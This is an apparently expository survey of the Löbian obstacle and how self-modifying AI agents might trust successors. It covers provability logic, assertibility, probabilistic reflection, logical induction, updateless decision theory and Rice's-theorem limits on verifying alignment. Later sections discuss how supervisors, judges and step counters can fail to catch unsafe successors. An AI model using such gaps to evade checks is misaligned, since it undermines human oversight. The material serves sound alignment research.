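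To see that the theories are consistent, suppose first that set theory contains a contradiction, and that k is the first number that encodes one. From Uk onwards, the extra axiom adds nothing because its condition is false, so these theories are equivalent to Peano arithmetic. The axiom of U(k−1) then correctly states that Uk is consistent, the axiom of U(k−2) correctly states that U(k−1) is consistent, and so on back to U0. So if set theory contains a contradiction, every Un is consistent, and set theory can prove this implication.

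If some Un were inconsistent, set theory could verify this by checking the proof of the contradiction, and could then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So if set theory is consistent, every Un is too.

The odd condition about set theory is necessary to keep the theories from proving too much about the sequence. Suppose that Peano arithmetic could prove that every Un proves the consistency of U(n+1). Let σ be the sentence "every Un is inconsistent", and let □ stand for provability in Peano arithmetic. Peano arithmetic could then reason:

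```
□σ  →  every Un proves σ, and so proves that U(n+1) is inconsistent
    →  every Un is inconsistent, since it also proves that U(n+1) is consistent
    →  σ
```

By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic would prove σ, and since Peano arithmetic proves only truths, every theory in the sequence would be inconsistent. The condition prevents this because Peano arithmetic can't prove that set theory is consistent. The drawback is that although A can approve B and B can approve C, the arithmetic they share can't prove that the approvals will always continue.

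An endless descent of theories can pass on P and H, but the button example shows that it can't ensure that the agents ever finish anything. Suppose a computer could list an endless sequence of sound theories, each proving that the next is sound for "eventually" claims as well. The agents could then reason about the button exactly as before, each leaving it to the next, and their theories would all have proved something false. Sound theories can't do that, so no such sequence exists.

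In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver (2013) wrote that the 2013 paper's two constructions of endless lines of agents were clever but had a "nonstandard flavor". A nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. Weaver thought that some such oddity was probably unavoidable unless the problem was changed.

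### Replacing "provable" with "assertible"

Weaver's own proposal adds to the theory a predicate for being *assertible*. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect justification for asserting it, which need not be a formal proof in any particular system. Write Jφ for "φ is assertible". Weaver's axioms allow J to be moved across "and", "or" and "for every number", and they also include

```
φ → Jφ                           capture
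J(φ → χ) → (Jφ → Jχ)             reasoning preserves assertibility
```

Weaver leaves out *release*, Jφ → φ, because it affirms every justification at once, including those that use release itself. Release also leads to a contradiction when applied to a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, capture would make it assertible, which contradicts L, so L is false. Release gives JL → L, and since L is false, L is not assertible. But that is equivalent to L, so L is also true, which is a contradiction. For similar reasons, Weaver does not assume "φ or not φ" for sentences that contain J.

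Let S be a sound theory that includes Peano arithmetic, and let S_J be S with J and its axioms added. Weaver shows that S_J proves that all its own theorems are assertible. The argument goes through a formal proof line by line, showing that the axioms are assertible and that each step preserves assertibility. S_J therefore proves □φ → Jφ for every φ, where □ now stands for provability in S_J. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because it concerns □φ → φ.

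A second result connects J to truth. If S is sound, S_J never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, and it never proves that a false one is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. The result requires S to be sound, not just consistent. For example, Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, but adding J to it produces a theory that proves J(0 = 1).

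Weaver's box rule lets an agent act on Jφ whenever it could act on φ. Suppose A's assistant uses the same theory and reports a proof that a route is safe, but the proof is too long for A to check. A can infer that "the route is safe" is assertible, so it may act. A simpler rule that let A act on □φ would also handle this case, but it would miss others. For example, A might prove "either the route is safe, or I can prove that it is" without knowing which half is true. On Weaver's axioms, each half makes the route's safety assertible, so A may act.

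Building a successor is harder, because A has to approve B's future judgements all at once. One of Weaver's suggestions is to let B prove theorems but not act. For a B that does act, he adds an endless list of number symbols, κ1, κ2, κ3 and so on, with axioms that make each one greater than the next by exactly 1. Let G be the agents' goal, and write J^κ G for G with κ copies of J in front of it. A takes an action only if it can prove that the action leads to J^κ1 G. B uses κ2, C uses κ3, and all of them reason in the same theory. If A can also prove that B will take some action, the argument is:

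```
A builds B  →  B takes some action b
            →  B has a proof that b leads to J^κ2 G
            →  it is assertible that b leads to J^κ2 G
            →  J(J^κ2 G)
            →  J^κ1 G                    because κ1 = κ2 + 1
```

Any finite number of Weaver's axioms for the κs can hold together, so the whole list is consistent. But no ordinary numbers satisfy all of them, because a sequence of natural numbers can't decrease forever. Weaver suggests thinking of κ1 as an unspecified, very large number. Later agents seem to face stricter rules because they have fewer copies of J, but none of the κs has a definite value, so he regards the rules as effectively equivalent. He also notes that these rules no longer satisfy the box rule.

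A more serious problem arises when G is "someone presses the button". Pressing it is always a permitted action, so each agent can prove that its successor will do something. By the derivation above, A may then build B instead of pressing the button, and B may build C, but no agent is ever required to press it. Weaver's second result doesn't prevent this, because it covers only ordinary numbers of Js, and κ1 has to be larger than every ordinary number. The proposal works well for an assistant that only proves theorems, but in a line of agents that act for themselves, an assertible goal may never be achieved.

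### Knowing without knowing that one knows

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) drops one of the conditions that Löb's theorem requires. The standard logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true. Many also assume *positive introspection*, which means that if an agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ. This corresponds to D3, the derivability condition by which T can prove that it has a proof. If the agent can also reason about self-referential sentences, Löb's theorem applies to its knowledge. Since "if I know φ, then φ" is an axiom for every φ, the agent then knows every φ, including false ones. The paper shows that several widely used logics of knowledge and belief fail in this way.

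One way to avoid the obstacle is to drop positive introspection. Instead of a strong link between belief and knowledge, the logic then requires only that an agent that believes φ not also believe that it fails to know φ. An agent can then believe "if I believe φ, then φ" without believing φ, which Löb's theorem would otherwise rule out.

The paper doesn't model a builder approving a successor, and using its axioms to do so wouldn't avoid the obstacle. Under these axioms, whatever an agent knows is true, so A can accept that if B knows an action is safe, then it is safe. This is the missing step, with "B knows" in place of "T proves". But A still has to show that B knows its actions are safe. From B's code, A can conclude only that B has checked proofs in T. To get from these proofs to knowledge, A has to assume that what T proves is true, which is the original missing step. A designer also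 can't drop D3 for provability in Peano arithmetic, because D3 is a fact about arithmetic.

These logics also have a more basic problem. Write Kφ for "the agent knows φ", and let N be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know N". Then:

```
KN → N           whatever is known is true
N → ¬KN          construction of N
¬KN              from the first two lines
N                construction of N
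KN               the agent knows whatever the logic proves
```

The third and fifth lines contradict each other, and none of the steps uses positive introspection. Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963, and philosophers call the puzzle the paradox of the knower. According to the paper, a logic for human-like agents must allow self-referential sentences, so it can't exclude N. The paper's logics avoid Löb's theorem, but their treatment of knowledge becomes inconsistent once they include N. The argument doesn't affect belief, since the logics don't assume that all beliefs are true.

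One could remove the principle that knowledge is always true. *Löb-Safe Logics* considers this but leaves it for future work, because removing the principle conflicts with nearly the whole philosophical tradition. It would also remove the axiom that A needed to trust B.

### Giving up multiplication

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to theories that can do enough arithmetic. Starting in the 1990s, the logician Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that do less arithmetic and can prove their own consistency. They replace addition and multiplication with basic operations, such as subtraction and division, that never produce a number larger than the one they start with. They can't prove that multiplication is *total*, meaning that every two numbers have a product.

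Multiplication matters because proofs are encoded as numbers. Joining two proofs produces a string about as long as both together, and its number is roughly the product of the two original numbers. A theory that can't prove that products always exist can't prove that any two proofs can be joined. The usual proof of Gödel's theorem repeatedly builds longer proofs from shorter ones, so it fails in such a theory.

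Willard's theories can keep addition, but then they prove their own consistency only for semantic tableau proofs, a restricted kind of proof. These proofs have no direct step from φ and "if φ, then χ" to χ, so they can't reuse earlier results in the normal way. To prove its own consistency for ordinary proofs, a theory also has to give up the claim that every number has a next number.

Suppose A and B both reason in a theory of this kind. A can prove that B's theory is consistent, but it still has to derive from this that B's actions are safe. The earlier argument that consistency is enough for "never" claims involves turning the record of any calculation into a proof. The proof is a longer string than the record, and a theory without multiplication can't show in general that the longer string exists. Willard obtained some restricted principles for trusting proofs, but a proof of consistency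 doesn't by itself remove the obstacle.

These theories can still prove a lot. Willard's method can preserve every theorem of Peano arithmetic of the form "no number has property P", where P is easy to check, and many safety claims have this form. But the theories have trouble proving that even ordinary programs finish. Suppose a delivery planner compares every parcel with every other, which takes about n² steps for n parcels. To prove that the planner always finishes, a theory has to prove that n² exists for every n. A theory that can prove this can also prove that multiplication is total, which these theories cannot do. They could therefore rule out some harmful outputs but could not prove that the planner will always produce an answer.

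### Can the trust stay outside the logic?

The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the logic doesn't need to change. It describes the obstacle as a limit on trust, where A trusts B's reasoning if A can formally prove that B's conclusions will be true. The author argues that every agent that acts on its logic already believes, without proof, that this logic is a reliable guide to the world. This belief is about how symbols relate to the things they stand for, so it isn't a statement in the logic. It also doesn't depend on who found a proof, so if A believes that proofs in T lead to truths, it should accept B's proofs in T as readily as its own. On this view, the problem that led researchers to probabilistic self-trust did not exist.

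A critic replied that T together with the belief that T is sound is a larger logic, T1. An agent that uses T1 can trust agents that use T, but not other agents that use T1, including exact copies of itself. The author said that the belief didn't change the agent's reasoning. The critic then couldn't see how the belief would help, and asked for a description of an agent that behaved differently because of it.

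The author answered that B doesn't need to share the belief and only has to produce valid proofs in T. The author added that if a definition of trust implies that agents can't trust themselves, the definition must be flawed. The author considered it a separate problem whether B would act on its proofs as A would like. The critic wanted A to be able to hand over whole tasks, and pointed out that if A may act only on proofs in T, it still can't decide to build B.

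The author is right if B only searches for proofs. The developers can program A to act whenever it learns that T proves an action safe, even if A hasn't seen the proof. If T is sound, this won't lead A to make mistakes, and only the developers need to believe that T is sound. This is the simpler rule that Weaver improved on, so it misses some cases, but it doesn't require a larger logic.

The critic is right if B acts for itself and A must prove in advance that B will be safe. B has not yet produced any proofs for A to check, so A must assume that whatever T proves is true, which means A is reasoning in T1. If B may also assume this, it acts on proofs in T1, which A has no reason to trust; otherwise, B is weaker than A. The critic later conceded that it was a mistake to insist on a definition of trust that forces the obstacle, since the original paper said only that Löb's theorem *seems*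 to present one.

The belief can in fact stay outside the logic even when B acts for itself, if the developers change what A has to prove. Suppose they define a standard, Q, for any system y:

```
Q(y)  means:  y takes an action only if T proves the action harmless in itself,
              and y builds a system z only if T proves Q(z)
```

"Harmless in itself" leaves aside whatever a new system might do later. The definition of Q mentions Q, but the method that produced the self-referential sentence in Löb's proof also works here. A has to prove that B has Q, not that B will be safe. This is a claim about the checks in B's code, so T can prove it without the reflection schema, even if B is a copy of A. If T is sound and A has Q, all of A's descendants have Q, and none of them ever does anything harmful. The line can continue forever without moving to weaker theories.

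This changes the agent's design, as the critic had asked, and keeps the trust outside the logic, as the author had wanted. But A only applies a standard that the developers chose because they believe T is sound. It never proves that B is safe, and if the developers are wrong about T, A can't use Q to find out. A also can't let B use a stronger theory, however good the reasons for adopting it, because B would then act on proofs that don't count under Q. And Q requires only that the systems do no harm, so they could go on building successors forever without pressing the button.

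## Does the obstacle remain when agents reason with probabilities?

All the agents discussed so far have needed a proof before acting. An agent that assigns probabilities could instead act, or approve a successor, when it is confident enough. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for this kind of reasoning. The obstacle therefore doesn't directly apply, but much more is needed to show that such an agent would approve its successors.

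### Trust to within a margin

Suppose B will take an action only if it assigns at least 95% probability to the action being safe. A reasons like B but has had less time to think. A trusts B's judgements to within one percentage point, so if A learned that B had assigned an action at least 95%, A would assign it at least 94%. If A requires 90% before it allows an action, it can let B act without knowing what B will do.

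The proof-based A could not rule out that B would prove that z, the impossible five-minute delivery, is safe. The probabilistic A can rule out that B will assign z at least a 95% probability of being safe. It can prove that z is unsafe, so it can also prove that it assigns this a probability very close to 1. If it knows that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, it can then prove that it assigns less than 95% to z being safe. B reasons the same way, so A can rule out that B will do z.

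A can therefore prove "if I assign at least 95% to z being safe, then z is safe", because the condition is false. This is a probabilistic instance of the reflection schema for a sentence that A can refute. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T never proves the ordinary version for such a sentence, which here is "if T proves that z is safe, then z is safe".

The proof of Löb's theorem breaks down at D3, the condition by which T can prove that it has a proof. Let the self-referential sentence ψ now be equivalent to "if I assign ψ at least 90%, then φ", and suppose the agent knows its own probabilities only approximately. If it assigns ψ at least 91%, it is nearly certain that it assigns ψ at least 90%, but it may be unsure about the 91%. Following the old proof then leads only to

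```
if I assign ψ at least 91%, then φ
```

This falls short of ψ, which also covers probabilities between 90% and 91%, so the next line of the proof, which asserts ψ, doesn't follow. The gap can be as small as we like but not zero, because an agent that knew its own probabilities exactly would satisfy every condition of the proof and end up believing contradictions.

Margins can add up over generations. If B also trusts C to within one point, A's trust in C may be two points short. But if the margin halves with each generation, the total never exceeds twice the first margin, so unlike with the descending theories, the line of successors doesn't have to end.

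However, A now accepts a B whose actions are each probably safe, while property P requires that a system never act unacceptably. If B takes 100 actions, each with an independent 5% chance of being unsafe, the chance that all of them are safe is about 0.6%.

### Can an agent know its own probabilities?

All this assumes that a coherent agent can have approximate knowledge of its own probabilities. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in 2013 that one can. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this result as a "loophole" in a theorem that the logician Alfred Tarski published in 1936. Tarski's theorem is that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a formula for its own truth, because the language could then form the sentence "this sentence is not true".

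Logicians usually respond by defining truth in a separate, richer language, or by accepting that some sentences are neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors found the second response unsatisfying, since the language has no way to test which of its sentences are undefined. They let the language contain a function P for the agent's own probabilities instead, with this principle for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

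```
if  a < P(φ) < b,  then  P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1
```

The P inside the quotation marks is a symbol in the agent's own language. If the agent assigns φ a probability of 70%, it is certain that it assigns φ a probability between 69% and 71%. The same holds for any narrower range around 70%, but the agent can't be certain that the probability is exactly 70%.

Exact knowledge of its own probabilities would lead an agent into contradiction. Let G be equivalent to "I assign G less than 30%". If the agent assigned G less than 30%, say 20%, it would be certain that it had done so. It would therefore be certain of G and would have to assign it 100%. If it assigned G 30% or more, it would be certain that G is false and would have to assign it 0%. An agent with only approximate knowledge of its probabilities can consistently assign G 30%. It is sure that its probability for G is extremely close to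 30%, and it gives about a 30% chance to the figure being very slightly lower.

The proof uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a consistent assignment of probabilities exists, but it does not show how to calculate one. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* cautions that the result does not resolve the Löbian obstacle, and that doing so would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it. The principle also concerns only what the agent knows about its own beliefs, so an agent could know its probabilities to within a millionth of a percent and still be badly wrong about the traffic.

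### Trusting one's later beliefs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that a computer could in principle run. The reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them each day as it thinks longer and sees more proofs. We can think of each probability as the price of a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. The paper constructs one by simulating a growing collection of traders and setting each day's prices so that none of them can exploit the market.

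A logical inductor can gain a kind of confidence in T that T can't prove. If T is consistent, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof of up to f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from T" approaches 1 as n increases. This holds for any computable function f, however fast it grows, and also for consistent theories stronger than the inductor's own. So A could become confident that a B with new axioms won't derive a contradiction in its next trillion steps. The proof-based A was even less able to approve such a B than one whose theory was only as strong as A's. But the inductor never becomes certain of the general sentence "T is consistent", whose probability converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

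The paper's self-trust theorem concerns what the inductor believes now about what it will believe later. In rough form:

```
E_now( φ | P_later(φ) > p )  ≳  p
```

The left side is the probability the inductor now assigns to φ, given that it will later assign φ a probability above p. The symbol ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that disappears as the days go by". Suppose the inductor now assigns 20% to a certain program finishing. Given that it will assign more than 95% next month, its current probability that the program finishes is at least about 95%. The inductor therefore treats a later change in its probabilities as having a good reason behind it.

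The rough form would be wrong for paradoxical sentences. Let φ be equivalent to "my later self will assign φ less than 50%". If the later self assigns 50% or more, φ is false, so an inductor that trusted its later self here would be mistaken. The exact theorem avoids this by making the condition gradual, so that a later probability counts only a little when it is just above p and fully once it is a small distance above. The inductor can then outperform its later self on the paradox while trusting it on ordinary questions, so self-trust again depends on a small margin.

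The theorem describes what happens in the long run over an endless sequence of sentences. It gives no date by which the inductor's trust becomes reliable. If A has to decide today whether to build B, it can't tell from the theorem whether it has been thinking for long enough. The theorem also covers a single inductor at an earlier and a later time, whereas B might be a different program with its own beliefs.

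More importantly, trusting an agent's beliefs is different from approving its actions. If φ were the sentence "B's next action will be safe", A would share B's confidence in it. But B might be confident that its next action is unsafe and take it anyway. For example, the red-seeking system in the maze could have excellent beliefs about where all the doors are and still seek red.

Agreement in beliefs doesn't prevent procrastination either. In the earlier button example, the agents could all be certain that a later one will press the button, and still nobody would. If nobody ever presses it, a logical inductor might go on expecting that someone eventually will, but its probability that someone will do so within f(n) days approaches 0 for any computable f. Giving the agents a computable deadline would therefore help.

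### Trust as having no wish to modify

*Understanding Trust* (Demski et al., 2025) deals directly with decisions. An earlier agent trusts a later one if it would not prefer to modify the later one when given the chance, so trust depends on which modifications are available. In most of the paper, the two agents are the same system at different moments, and a set of properties tiles if the system at earlier moments trusts itself at later ones.

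The agents maximise expected utility, but many such agents don't trust themselves. Suppose Omega, a being that predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10), and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying loses $10, so an agent that updates on what it has seen will refuse, even though its earlier self would have wanted to make it pay.

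*Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this conflict. The agent evaluates its options with the probabilities it had before it observed anything, so it does what it would have wanted to commit to, and it pays. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy in one calculation. His first, UDT 1.0, considers one situation at a time:

```
on observing o, choose the action a with the highest
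E(utility | I do a when I observe o)
```

The tiling proof for UDT 1.1 is short. It assumes that two policies with the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility. For every policy that includes rewriting the agent's own code, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting, so the agent never gains by rewriting itself. But this agent has worked out in advance what it will do in every situation, which leaves its later self nothing to decide. The proof therefore doesn't help with a successor whose choices the agent can't foresee.

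### A tiling theorem for UDT 1.0

With UDT 1.0, the agent leaves later decisions for later. Suppose A chooses between a small and a large van on Monday, and between the coast road and the hill road on Tuesday. The table gives the number of parcels that will arrive on time:

| | Coast road | Hill road |
|---|---|---|
| Small van | 80 | 85 |
| Large van | 70 | 95 |

On Monday, A can also rewrite its code to fix Tuesday's road. The main theorem is that A never strictly prefers such a rewrite, given five assumptions:

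| Assumption | In the example |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A rewrite fixes exactly one other choice, such as Tuesday's road, and can't force A to rewrite itself again. |
| Fine-grained fairness | Fixing the coast road in advance is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so and then choosing the coast road anyway. |
| Faith in joint argmax | If A knows only that Tuesday's road will be the one from the best van-and-road pair, it still expects to do as well as that pair. |
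| Action coordination | A is certain that the road that looks best on its own is also the road from the best pair. |
| Knowledge of the decision procedure | A is certain that it chooses by UDT 1.0, though it need not know which road it will choose. |

The proof compares a rewrite with A's ordinary options in a series of steps, none of which lowers the value. For the option "take the small van and fix the coast road", it goes as follows:

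```
small van, with a rewrite that fixes the coast road     80
= small van, given the coast road                       80   fairness
≤ best van, given the coast road                        80
≤ best van-and-road pair                                95
≤ best van, given whichever road is in the best pair    95   faith in joint argmax
= best van, given whichever road looks best alone       95   action coordination
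= best van                                              95   knowledge of procedure
```

A can therefore do at least as well by choosing a van and leaving Tuesday's decision until Tuesday. Committing to the hill road in advance and taking the large van would also be worth 95, so the theorem shows that A has no reason to make a rewrite, but doesn't rule one out.

Action coordination excludes cases in which A expects its own choices to fit together badly. Suppose A must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. Red is the better choice if A assigns a probability above two-thirds to its other choice being red. If A is almost sure that its other choice is red, it chooses red and expects about $5. It would strictly prefer to choose green now and rewrite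 the other choice to green, if it could, because it would then get $10.

Fairness excludes environments that reward or punish an agent for how it thinks. Excluding punishment for being written in the wrong programming language seems harmless, but the same rule conflicts with a reading of P that permits honest mistakes but not deliberate falsehoods. A utility function that depended on this difference would assign different values to two systems with the same outward behaviour, so the theorem would not cover it.

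The limit on self-modification is the most restrictive for the tower. A rewrite here changes only one decision, whereas a useful successor usually has a better way of making many. A rewrite also can't lead to another rewrite, so the theorem doesn't cover an A that builds B so that B can build C. Demski and colleagues call the restriction severe but expect that later work can weaken it considerably. They think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was good if its consequences continue forever.

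They also think that faith in joint argmax is too strong. It resembles knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. A doesn't have to predict its later choice, but it must estimate how well that choice will turn out as accurately as if it could predict the choice.

### When the agent cannot calculate everything

In the proof, A reasons about its own future expectations, which raises the same self-reference problems. The 2013 probabilistic theory could handle them, but nobody can compute its probabilities. Demski and colleagues therefore want to base UDT on logical induction, and they describe two difficulties.

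One problem is that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little computation. An agent that acts on what its earliest self would have wanted could be following nonsense. But UDT doesn't always ignore what it learns. Suppose Omega's coin is biased, and the agent sees some practice flips first. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same flips, UDT uses them to estimate the chance of heads and pays if it is less than 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, UDT ignores the practice flips and pays. The hope is to find conditions under which UDT would learn from its own calculations in the same selective way.

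The other difficulty is that the agent's observations now include its own changing beliefs, and a full description of those beliefs is longer than any sentence to which the inductor currently assigns a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that can treat a new set of beliefs as an observation. The paper conjectures that this and a few further conditions would support a tiling theorem, but it doesn't prove one.

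*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later note, relaxes the assumption about chess moves by letting A's estimate of its later choice fall short by some amount ε. The proof uses this assumption only once, and the steps after it are exact equalities, so the error does not grow. A may now prefer a rewrite to its best ordinary option, but by no more than ε. For example, if A expects its Tuesday choice to bring in 93 parcels instead of 95, it will prefer to commit to the hill road on Monday, by a margin of 2 parcels. Errors in action coordination and in knowledge of the procedure add terms to the bound in the same way.

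The note then argues that the total error shrinks if A faces the same kind of choice repeatedly and learns from the results. It uses a model of agents with limited computing power (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) to show that A's average preference for rewriting itself, over all rounds so far, tends to zero. But large errors can continue forever even as the average tends to zero. If A made a serious error in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it would make 1,000 of them in the first million rounds, or one in every thousand, and the proportion would keep falling. That may be good enough for choosing roads, but it is much less reassuring when a single bad rewrite could be permanent.

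The learning agent also has to reach action coordination, which the original theorem assumed. One version of the new result requires that A's choice of van give no information about its choice of road, and that one van be the best on both roads. A second version drops the requirement about information, but the van A chooses must still be the best on both roads. The example above does not meet the conditions of either version, since the small van is better on the coast road and the large one on the hill road.

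A third version needs neither condition, but A must commit to trying every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, in a shrinking share of the rounds. A doesn't have to try any rewrites, because it can get the same information by pretending to have made them. This works if each combination has a stable average result. But if one of the ordinary actions is unacceptable, A will keep taking it, so A can't have P.

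### What tiling preserves

Tiling in this sense preserves an agent's goals and its way of deciding. To prove H, the property that a system and all its descendants have P, the earlier induction needed a condition Q that implies P and that holds for everything a system with Q builds. Here Q would be something like "chooses by UDT 1.0 with this utility function, and meets the theorem's assumptions". Demski and colleagues point out that a tiling argument fails unless every property it uses also tiles, so the systems an agent builds must meet the theorem's assumptions as well as share the agent's goals.

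Whether Q implies P depends on the utility function. The theorem applies to both a door-seeking A and a red-seeking A, and gives the red-seeker no reason to change. Even a utility function that counts deception as very bad allows some risk of it. If deceiving a customer counts the same as losing 1,000 parcels, A will accept a one-in-a-million chance of deceiving a customer to get one more parcel delivered on time.

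The theorem also covers only changes A makes to its own later choices. If A writes or trains B as a separate system, building B could count as an ordinary action, and the theorem allows A to prefer any ordinary action it expects to turn out well. *Tiling Without Omniscience* leaves open what happens when a successor has its own beliefs, because the proof uses a single set of probabilities to evaluate every option. A may also fail to get the successor it wants, for example if it trains a red-seeker by mistake.

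## How are successors checked without a proof for all generations?

Under the tiling theorem, A has no reason to rewrite its own later choices, but nobody can use the theorem to find out whether the B that A has just trained seeks doors or red objects, so someone has to check B itself. If the developers check each successor when it appears, they don't need a proof about generations that don't exist yet. But no single program can reliably check every successor that might turn up, which rules out the simplest plan of writing one checker and running it on each successor in turn.

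### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved the relevant theorem in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program outputs on each input:

```
If some programs have the property and others lack it,
no algorithm correctly decides, for every program,
whether that program has it.
```

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result of 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M ever stops when it runs on w. Suppose we had a perfect checker for property P, never acting unacceptably. Given any M and w, we could write this program:

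```
on any input:
1.  run M on w and discard the result
2.  if that run ends, promise a delivery time that no van can meet
```

If M never stops on w, the new program never reaches line 2, so it outputs nothing and has P. If M stops, the new program outputs the false promise and lacks P. The checker would therefore determine whether M stops on w, and Turing showed that no algorithm can do that for every M and w.

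Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's output, while P may also depend on how the program computes it. The construction still works if line 2 performs a forbidden computation. But properties of the code's form, such as being under a thousand lines long, are easy to check.

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about the soundness of its own proofs, whereas Rice's theorem limits what an algorithm can decide about programs in general. A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound, which avoids Löb's limit, but no stronger theory or faster computer provides a perfect checker. A checker can avoid wrong answers by returning "don't know" when it can't decide, but this doesn't help with Löb's theorem. The proof-based A already worked this way, because it refused any successor that it had no proof about, and it still had to refuse an equally strong B whose code it could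 read in full.

### Can one general system supervise another?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ be the rule that turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). The resulting theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) have the same safety status (both safe or both unsafe). It assumes that programs with the same behaviour have next versions with the same behaviour, and that Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under these assumptions, whether a program keeps its safety status under Φ depends only on its behaviour, and some programs keep it while others don't, so Rice's theorem applies.

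The theorem also assumes that a program that never answers counts as unsafe. Such a program has P, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover P. But the same proof works for P as long as Φ preserves the status of some programs and changes the status of others.

The theorem doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe now will be safe after its next change. The paper's own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and every rewrite produces a program that answers at most one input. So if we know that a program x is safe now, we know that its next version won't be. No algorithm can decide whether x was safe to begin with.

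The conclusion does hold for systems that can replace themselves with any program. For any program N, we can write a planner A that plans today's deliveries correctly and installs N tomorrow. If we judge A only by its own deliveries, we know it has P, whatever N is. But an algorithm that decided, for every such A, whether it has Pmeta would have to decide whether an arbitrary N has P, which is impossible by Rice's theorem.

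Gumbau Mezquita argues that using a second general system to supervise the first only moves the problem. A supervisor that watches a fixed, limited set of inputs can miss a change that affects a single input outside that set. To avoid this, a supervisor must be as general as the system it supervises. If it also modifies itself, the theorem applies to it too, and a third system above it would have the same problem. A finite tower of supervisors always leaves the top one unchecked, and an infinite tower has no level where checking becomes decidable.

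This argument assumes that every supervisor modifies itself. Wanting a general supervisor doesn't justify that assumption, because developers can leave a general program unchanged. The point about unwatched inputs applies only to a supervisor that judges by behaviour. The line-by-line proof checker, suggested earlier as a way to end the regress of checkers, avoids both problems because it works from proofs and never needs to change.

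The undecidability results therefore rule out a universal checker, but they leave open whether developers can verify a particular system they designed to be verifiable. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can check one fixed, finite system at one moment, and treats it as an empirical question whether any particular system's development will ever go wrong unnoticed.

### Systems that halt by design

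In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) start from the same theorem but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They stress that the theorem concerns *arbitrary* systems. Developers could instead start with a finite set of components they have proved aligned, and combine them only by operations that preserve alignment. This yields an infinite set of systems, all aligned by construction.

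Their main design rule is that a system must always halt. An ordinary neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts because it performs a fixed amount of computation on each input. Suppose we also have a *judge*, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If inputs are L bits long, we can run the network on all 2ᴸ of them and judge every output. This makes alignment decidable, but the check is rarely practical because there are far too many inputs. A could rarely work out all of B's actions in advance for the same reason.

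A less demanding method is to run the judge during use and return a harmless standard answer whenever it rejects an output. This filter works on any model that halts, but it can fail when a model runs in a loop, as language models do when they work as agents. The loop may never end, which leaves no final output to check. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a step counter, or a similar mechanism, that forces the system into a final state.

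Halting makes a system's alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned, and someone still has to write the judge that decides whether its output is acceptable. This is especially hard for a system that builds others. The judge can check a delivery time against the timetable, but if system A outputs a program B, the judge has to decide whether B is acceptable, and Rice's theorem applies again unless there are limits on what B can be. One could require every B to include the same judge and the same counter, which a judge can confirm by reading B's code. The guarantee then passes from each generation to the next, but every generation depends on one judge that none of them may improve.

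Gumbau Mezquita replies to a later version of this proposal, published in 2025, and grants that exhaustive search can verify a single finite system that always halts, although the search may take impossibly long. Gumbau Mezquita mainly objects that a self-modifying system may turn into any of infinitely many finite systems. Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem implies that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a suitable logical language, whether it holds in all finite structures.

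This is a good objection if A may design B freely, but developers who use only approved components don't need a method that covers all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita similarly concedes, when discussing safeguards, that the theorem about self-modification may no longer apply if a system can change itself only in a small, fixed set of ways. This restriction also reduces the system's ability to improve.

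### An error allowance for each generation

Developers who want fewer restrictions can test each successor and accept some risk of error. The risk adds up over generations. If each check has an independent 1% chance of wrongly approving a successor, the chance of at least one wrong approval in 100 generations is

```
1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%
```

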